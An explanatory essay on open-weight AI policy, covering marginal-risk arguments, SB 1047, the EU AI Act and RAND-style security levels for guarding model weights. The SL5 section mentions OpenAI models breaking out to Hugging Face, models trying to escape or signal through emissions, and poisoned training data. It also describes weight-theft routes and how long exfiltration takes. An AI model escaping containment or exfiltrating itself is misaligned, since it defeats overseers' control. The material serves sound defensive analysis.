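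Phishing is a useful example because people had predicted it for both GPT-2 and LLaMA. The claim that "criminals will use it for phishing" is too vague to test without a specific attacker, victim and method. In one version of the senators' example, a fraudster runs LLaMA on a rented machine and wants to send ten thousand parents a personal message, posing as a son who has lost his phone and needs money.

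The existing risk is the amount of such fraud that would happen anyway. Fraudsters were using this story before language models could write it, and they can reuse one template thousands of times. They can also use a hosted model. Julian Hazell, one of Seger's co-authors, showed this in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023) by using OpenAI's hosted models to write individual phishing messages to more than 600 British members of parliament, each for a fraction of a cent. If closed models will also write the messages, opening another model adds less risk than it first appears.

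Existing defences against fraud start working after the fraudster has written the message. Mail and telephone companies block suspicious senders, browsers warn about dangerous links, and banks delay unusual payments. A parent who gets a message supposedly from their son can ring him to check. A better-written message still has to get past all these defences, most of which do not depend on spotting bad prose.

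Showing that LLaMA added risk would require evidence that fraudsters using it reach or deceive more people than fraudsters using templates or a hosted model, not just a sample of convincing text. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. He had an interest in the answer because he ran a company that built open models. His point is convincing for bulk advertising, where every message is the same, but weaker for personal fraud, which used to take a person's time for each target. An open model also gives fraudsters a clear advantage, because no company can see what they are doing and close their accounts.

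Filters that count messages and check senders can adapt if fraudsters merely send more messages. But if each message mentions the son's real school and his dog's name, the defence depends more on the parent, as it did in the voice fraud that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

The remaining step is to say what could overturn the estimate. The estimate assumes that hosted models stay fairly easy to misuse and that victims report enough fraud for researchers to notice a change. If developers made the safeguards on hosted models much stronger, the same open model would add more risk than before.

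On this reasoning, the marginal risk of LLaMA for phishing in 2023 was probably small, though nobody had measured it well. Kapoor and his co-authors likewise found that, across several kinds of misuse, existing studies were not good enough to establish the marginal risk. They did not conclude that it was always low, and they thought the evidence against open image generators was considerably stronger for sexual images of real people made without consent. The senators had also raised this danger, using Stable Diffusion as their example.

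The method has two weaknesses. As with OpenAI's comparison of GPT-2's sizes, small additions can add up, because each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date would help. The second weakness is harder to fix, because good evidence of added harm usually comes from real use, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Demanding proof first is reasonable when the worst outcome is more spam, but much less so when it is an epidemic. Seger and her co-authors were mostly concerned with harms on that scale. The two papers were closer than the public argument suggested. Both supported opening many models, and they differed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof for the most capable ones.

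### The US government's review

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend policy. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

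The work fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, organised a joint letter defending openness, and several academics who had worked on the marginal-risk paper submitted their own analysis. Meanwhile, legislators in California and the European Union were working on binding rules.

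The NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. Using the marginal-risk approach, it found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, so it advised against them for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models' risks, compare it with thresholds for concern, and keep the ability to act, possibly by limiting access to a model. The most advanced closed models could serve as an early warning, since open models tend to catch up with them.

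This advice was a reasonable answer to the problem of late evidence, because officials who saw a dangerous ability in a closed model might have some months to prepare before an open model matched it. But it depended on somebody doing the monitoring, and without staff, tests and agreed thresholds, it amounted to leaving things as they were.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The NTIA had already finished its report, but the revocation removed the policy that the report was meant to serve. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American models rather than Chinese ones. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would also evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

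That centre has done some of what the NTIA wanted. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It reported that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those figures are useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but less useful for the NTIA's question of whether to restrict open models, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals. To answer that question, the government needs to measure what a model can do without its safeguards and how much that adds to existing tools. It does not appear to have set public thresholds for when those results would lead it to restrict an open model.

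## California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: lobbying over open models

In 2024, months after the NTIA began studying whether to restrict open weights, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release some models at all. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February. The European Union had settled the main terms of its AI Act in December 2023. In both places, companies and academics who favoured open models lobbied against holding developers responsible for what others do with their weights. California's governor vetoed the bill, and the European law gave open models a partial exemption.

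### What SB 1047 required

As both houses passed it, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

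The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation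 and legal compliance.

The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents, including stolen weights, within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been about $10 million, plus any damages.

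### Why developers of open models objected

A company that hosts its model can meet these duties with refusals, filters and account bans, but it can rely on far fewer safeguards if it publishes the weights. Suppose a covered model could guide someone through making a nerve agent, but its developer has trained it to refuse. If the developer publishes the weights, a stranger can remove the refusals. The bill required developers to consider such modifications in their tests, so this developer would have to judge its model roughly as if it had no safeguards, and might conclude that it could host the model but not publish the weights.

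SB 1047 therefore did not ban open release, but it would have been stricter with a dangerous open model than with a hosted model of the same ability. Seger and her co-authors had recommended much the same thing. But the difference could be decisive for a company whose business depended on publishing its best model. The bill also did not say how much risk was unreasonable.

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, favoured the bill but doubted that developers could vouch for modified copies of their models. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had trained the model further, using nearly a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. But OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples,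 which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore make a safe model unsafe long before responsibility passed to the person who did it.

The final wording was also confusing, because its definition of a derivative, read literally, left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill counted fine-tuning as a modification and still required developers to test for the effects of later modifications.

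### The campaign against the bill, and its supporters

The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

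Larger companies mostly worked through committees and trade associations. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a legislative analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having "concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade groups, argued that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, which would make it harder for them to release their models openly.

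In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed SB 1047. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the House, called it "ill informed". OpenAI then sent a letter opposing the bill. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that OpenAI's letter contained few arguments of its own and instead cited the members of Congress. He also complained that Pelosi had cited Li and the members, whose claims he considered false. A politician without time to read the bill could easily have counted these statements as several independent judgements.

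Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also endorsed it. The state's branch of a large service workers' union supported it too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that usually defends open software, told the committee in June that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" among people who work on AI.

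### Jail, kill switches and start-ups

Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener pointed out on 1 July in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not be perjury.

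a16z (2024) made a better version of the complaint in its reply of 2 August, pointing out that officers would have to swear to estimates of risks that nobody can measure precisely. They might fear prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster, and their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative. Start-ups made a similar objection in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Amendments in August removed the perjury clause. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, though existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied.

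Opponents said SB 1047's "kill switch" requirement meant that a developer would have to be able to shut down every copy of its model, including copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear".

They had not made it quite so clear. The June draft defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". As a16z noticed, the last phrase applied only to derivatives. But the draft also counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the most natural reading was that a downloaded copy had to be shut down only if the developer controlled it. The ambiguity was real, but the opponents chose the less likely reading. The version that passed in late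 August removed the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" as well, so by September it was wrong to say that the bill required a shutdown switch in every downloaded copy.

Some of a16z's claims about how the bill would affect start-ups were inaccurate. It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the duties fell on "developers", a term that included only people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. It also said that three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. These models had used that much computing for their original training, which had a separate, higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached that level.

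The firm was right, however, that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, so small companies could one day have come under it as computing got cheaper. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum. The firm also correctly observed that some start-ups already raised well over $100 million to train models, but a company that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model can probably afford to test it.

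Opponents also disagreed about where the bill would apply, a question only a court could have settled. Y Combinator said in its letter that the bill would not cover companies outside California, so developers would leave the state. Wiener said that it covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. But a16z said that the bill did not require developers to do business in California or have any other link to the state, and that it might breach constitutional limits on state interference with commerce elsewhere.

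Several other amendments answered particular objections:

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers who wanted an exemption had to certify a model as harmless before training it | The Assembly committee abolished the exemption in June and made all covered models follow the same rules |
| A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would add bureaucracy | The August amendments gave its main tasks to an existing state agency |
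| Nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant | The August amendments required "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law |
| Developers might face penalties when nothing had gone wrong | The August amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
| Developers might be blamed for harm their model had not made easier | The August amendments limited the bill to harms that a model caused or "materially enabled" |

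The last of these restored part of a marginal-risk test, like the one Kapoor and his co-authors had proposed. An earlier draft had counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The Assembly committee removed this wording in June because it would have produced odd results. For example, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could have argued that the same harm was possible with a knife. The final bill instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that harm would still count if a model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon, even though the papers were public.

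### The veto and SB 53

The bill, by then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions of a large system.

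Newsom vetoed the bill, as the campaign against it wanted, but he did not mention open models, and his reasoning could justify regulating more developers rather than fewer. He also accepted that there was a problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

His criticism of the size threshold is partly right, since the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. But any rule based on abilities requires testing models first, and with a threshold, companies at least know in advance whether they must test theirs. Under the bill, the amount of computing determined which developers had to run tests, and the test results determined whether they could release the model.

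Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academics to advise on a replacement. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of a draft of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the Senate's vote as 37 to 0. Newsom signed the final version that September.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and it kept Wiener's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an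 unreasonable risk. A developer may therefore publish the weights of a very capable model in California, as long as it follows its own plan and has disclosed how it assesses the danger.

### Mistral, France and the European exemption

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly regulated uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models. Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, released its first model with open weights in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected to the new duties and argued that the law should regulate products built on models rather than the models themselves.

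The French government took a similar position. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and critics saw a conflict of interest. The government had its own reason to oppose binding rules, since it wanted Europe to have an AI company that could compete with the American ones.

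Mensch's argument is sensible for many harms. A model needs less scrutiny when it drafts advertisements than when it is used in a hospital, and the hospital's supplier knows more about that use than Mistral does. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from the model itself. Someone who downloads a model to design a weapon has no product to regulate, and a small company that builds on a faulty model may be unable to find or fix the fault.

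Negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act in December 2023. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, so one that bans certain uses, as Llama 2's does, is unlikely to qualify.

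The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell between the two.

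Mistral and its allies won relief from paperwork for smaller open models, but not the freedom from binding rules that the November paper had sought. The law does not forbid the open release of a systemic-risk model, and it contains nothing like California's much-disputed shutdown duty. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not affect copies people already have.

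### The movement's own case

On 31 October 2023, during the European negotiations and just before a summit on AI safety in Britain, advocates of openness set out their position in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Mensch and O from Mistral; Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister; Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau from Meta; two Hugging Face employees; and a partner at a16z. Signatories with much less money at stake included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2.

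The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison", arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer because independent researchers can study its risks and regulators can monitor it better. They also warned that hurried rules could concentrate power in a few companies.

Their point about scrutiny is well supported. For example, the researchers who used Vicuna's weights to discover attacks on closed models could not have done the same work as easily through a chat page. But the statement does not discuss what happens when scrutiny reveals a danger that nobody can fix in the copies already downloaded. It also argues against the extreme position that tight proprietary control is the "only path" to safety, whereas Seger and her co-authors had defended open release for most models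 a month earlier. The signatories said they differed on how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement does not show that all of them opposed every limit.

### Who gains from regulation

Many opponents of SB 1047 called it regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Safety rules impose costs such as lawyers, auditors and testing staff, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. a16z argued in its August letter that the certificates would burden entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". A rule that only a hosted model can satisfy would help closed laboratories even more, because it would remove a free alternative to their products.

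The suspicion had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for the government to license the most capable models when he testified to the Senate subcommittee that later wrote to Zuckerberg. OpenAI could expect to get a licence, unlike many of its rivals.

But the companies that should have gained from SB 1047 did not support it. Transformer found in the summer of 2024 that no big technology company had publicly backed the bill, and that all the main ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did. Transformer acknowledged that belonging to a group does not prove agreement with all its positions, but OpenAI opposed the bill in its own letter that August. Anthropic fits the accusation best, because it told Newsom the same month that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. However, it had first asked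 for weaker enforcement, and it did not fully endorse the bill.

Regulatory capture is therefore a poor explanation of how SB 1047 came about. The complaint about the bill's effects is still partly valid, because a rule can favour hosted models even if their owners oppose it. Legislators can reduce that advantage by exempting models that are cheap to train, as both California and the EU did. They can't remove it for the most dangerous models without ignoring the fact that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights it has released.

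The defenders of open models also had commercial interests. Meta hoped that outside developers would improve its products, and a16z invested in companies that published models or built on them. Both a16z and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so it is hard to describe them simply as defenders of small companies against big ones. In February 2024, two months after the European compromise, Mistral launched its strongest model without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Its openness had been a business decision, which it was entitled to change.

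The arguments on both sides may still have been sincere. Biderman and Gokaslan had published models before there was much money in doing so, and Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The financial alliances also did not closely match the split between open and closed models. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

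## Keeping model weights in high-security facilities

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their largest models against theft, and the EU AI Act now does, but neither explains in detail how. The usual reference is RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, about how someone might steal a model and what it would take to stop them.

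One reason to concentrate on protecting the weights is that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while the computing needed to run such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a company's other secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people need to read the whole file. A model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

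### How a thief could reach the weights

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as phishing messages and stolen passwords. Others exploit flaws in machine-learning software, or use a crafted prompt to make the computer hosting the model run the attacker's code. An attacker could also record the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off, bribe an employee, apply for a job to gain access, or break in with guns. Nevo and colleagues generally included a method only if they found evidence that a real attack had used it, or if enough of their experts vouched for it.

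Many of these routes are cheap. A USB cable sold commercially for $180 gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers began their break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

Many of the routes to a model's weights are also independent, so strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company could patch every server and still lose its model through a second copy left on a less protected machine. By 2024 RAND knew of one, arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly. It cited LLaMA and a Mistral model whose leak Mistral had confirmed that January.

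### Five levels of protection

RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level should stop most attacks by the matching class and any weaker class. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the resource figures that define each class. These figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

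| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary good practice: access controls, software updates, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
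| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

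SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of security practices that many companies already had. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker is already an employee or has access to an employee's computer. It therefore reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and has the remaining people use the model through software that prevents them from copying it. An insider with little money but a senior researcher's login can be more dangerous than a criminal gang with a much larger budget.

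At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software at critical points, because state agencies may hold many zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A physical device, rather than a program, limits how fast data can leave. The company also uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, and it must vet its investors. These measures guard against operations that RAND estimated the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year.

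SL5 isolates the weights from outside networks, except for copies in production use. People with permission to enter do so only under supervision, and there is no backup method for recovering a lost encryption key. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level, that reaching it would probably require government help, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

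The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses. Security specialists can learn from past break-ins, but many of RAND's government interviewees said that the most advanced operations they knew of had never become public.

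The levels also assume that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND acknowledged that a company would find it much harder to resist its own government, which can use state power within its own borders.

### Inside an SL5 network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists things AI companies would need to build, buy and organise to reach SL5, the highest security level. It covers only the measures that take years to arrange. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributions, but states that this doesn't imply their endorsement.

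The design was meant for a company whose models do most of its AI research. It makes little provision for customers because such a company was expected to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Staff train, study and use the company's most sensitive models inside it. The network can include several data centres and offices, but all must meet the same building rules. A researcher in San Francisco could work with a model in another state, but only from a secured room.

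An air gap also helps against a model that tries to escape. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to reach the internet, and an air-gapped network would have had no connection for them to find. OpenAI later adopted stricter rules for internal work. Thiergart and colleagues note that many defences against spies also work against a misaligned model, but they left measures aimed specifically at models for a later version.

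Inside the SL5 network, the machines that handle the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Training, fine-tuning and answering requests happen there because each requires the weights. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can run unreviewed code on the rest of the network. For example, a powerful model in an enclave could send out a short plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside could write the code and run it in a confined environment.

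Even inside the enclave, the design treats the computers that contain the AI chips as untrusted. Data should be decrypted only inside the chip and encrypted again before it leaves. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and chip makers' commercial security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture, so AI companies need to request them years ahead.

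Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. To move a whole model between them, staff would have to carry it on encrypted disks. This heavily restricts a company that wants to train one model across distant data centres, because the sites need to exchange large updates during training. The paper suggests that some types of training might work with one delivery of disks a day, but it calls the idea speculative and asks readers for better ones.

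Other traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that if a spy finds a flaw in one, the other still protects the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". The draft also requires hardened or alarmed conduits for cables that carry enclave traffic outside the secured area, even if the traffic is encrypted. The government's usual rules for classified rooms require such conduits only for unencrypted traffic. According to the draft, even these precautions may not protect a long-distance link from a leading state.

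Incoming data poses a separate risk. A model needs new training material, and an attacker could hide text in it that later causes the model to misbehave. The draft requires the company to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, scan it automatically and have people review at least some of what the scanners flag. According to the draft, no existing scanner can reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An air gap doesn't solve this, because someone still has to carry the data across it.

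### How long a theft would take

The enclave's last defence is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Because a model is so much larger than the answers it gives, a limit that lets the answers through should still make the model very slow to copy out, even if an attacker has defeated every other defence unnoticed.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits. Copying the whole file out through a connection that carries one million bits per second (1 Mbit/s) would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days. At 1 Gbit/s, a thousand times faster, it would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. A security team would have a reasonable chance of noticing the slower transfer before it finished, but very little chance of reacting to the faster one in time.

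A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in four bits, as LLaMA's users did to fit the model on their own machines. But using the whole connection would be conspicuous. A thief who used only a tenth of the 1 Mbit/s connection to avoid notice would need about two and a half years to copy the full file, and by then the model might be out of date.

The same limit applies to honest users. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. That could be enough for a research department, but not for a public chatbot with millions of users. The company could serve more people within the limit by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

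RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views make sense if the experts had different users in mind. The limits also give small models little protection, because a model with ten billion parameters could be copied out over the slower connection in under a day. The draft doesn't set a speed, so each company would have to choose one based on the size of its model and the number of people who need answers from it.

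Nor does a speed limit prevent distillation. It only reduces the number of answers that a rival can collect.

### Buildings and staff

The draft takes its building rules from the US government's standards for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Staff enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. They may not bring in wireless devices, and the room may not contain cameras or microphones for video calls.

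Shielding has to stop radio signals from escaping, because a spy nearby could use them to work out what a computer is doing. Fluctuations in the power supply can reveal similar information, so the room needs equipment to smooth them out. Enclave machines that process the protected models also need their own shielded racks, which cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of the original. An advanced model might also deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message. Whether the racks need that much shielding is an open question.

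The government approves such rooms in the intelligence agencies, but under the draft, a company's own security chief would approve them. The draft raises the question of whether this gives real assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a security chief who finds a gap in a wall shortly before an important training run will be under pressure to start the run anyway.

The draft divides staff into five sensitivity levels by how close they get to the weights. Only people at the highest level may enter the secured rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present. Two people, at least one of them from the highest level, must also approve every operation on the weights. A corrupt employee therefore could not copy the model without deceiving or recruiting a colleague.

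All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one Americans complete for a government security clearance. At the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. Staff from the third level up report their foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the highest level accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company rescreens its most trusted people every 13 months.

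Vetting by companies is still weaker than government vetting, because a private company can use only the records it may lawfully see. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor its staff. According to the paper, companies may need classified government contracts or new laws to vet people well enough. This gap matters because the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a major danger.

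### What companies and laboratories have put in place

Commercial security is some way below this level. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, restrictions on which programs employees' computers could run, and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The last of these uses the same idea as the SL5 bandwidth limit.

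Anthropic's ASL-3 covers less than RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect against criminals and other attackers without state backing. Shortly before the release, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the requirement, whereas SL3 counts a senior member of the research team as a potential attacker. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate.

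Google DeepMind refers to RAND's security levels by number. Nevo later criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, since SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. DeepMind's February 2025 policy recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. But these levels are targets, and setting a target is no evidence that a company has met it.

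Government laboratories already have some of the secure buildings and vetted staff that companies lack. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The arrangement shows that a commercial model can run in a high-security facility, but the facility protects only the copy kept there. OpenAI continued to serve customers from its own systems, where a thief could try to steal the same weights.

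### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to make the protection of model weights a condition of sending them abroad. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. This control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047.

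Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could keep such weights in many foreign data centres without applying for a licence each time, if they met security conditions. The government expected to refuse licences for most other recipients. The rule restricted where the weights could go, so an American company could still answer requests from foreign customers over the network.

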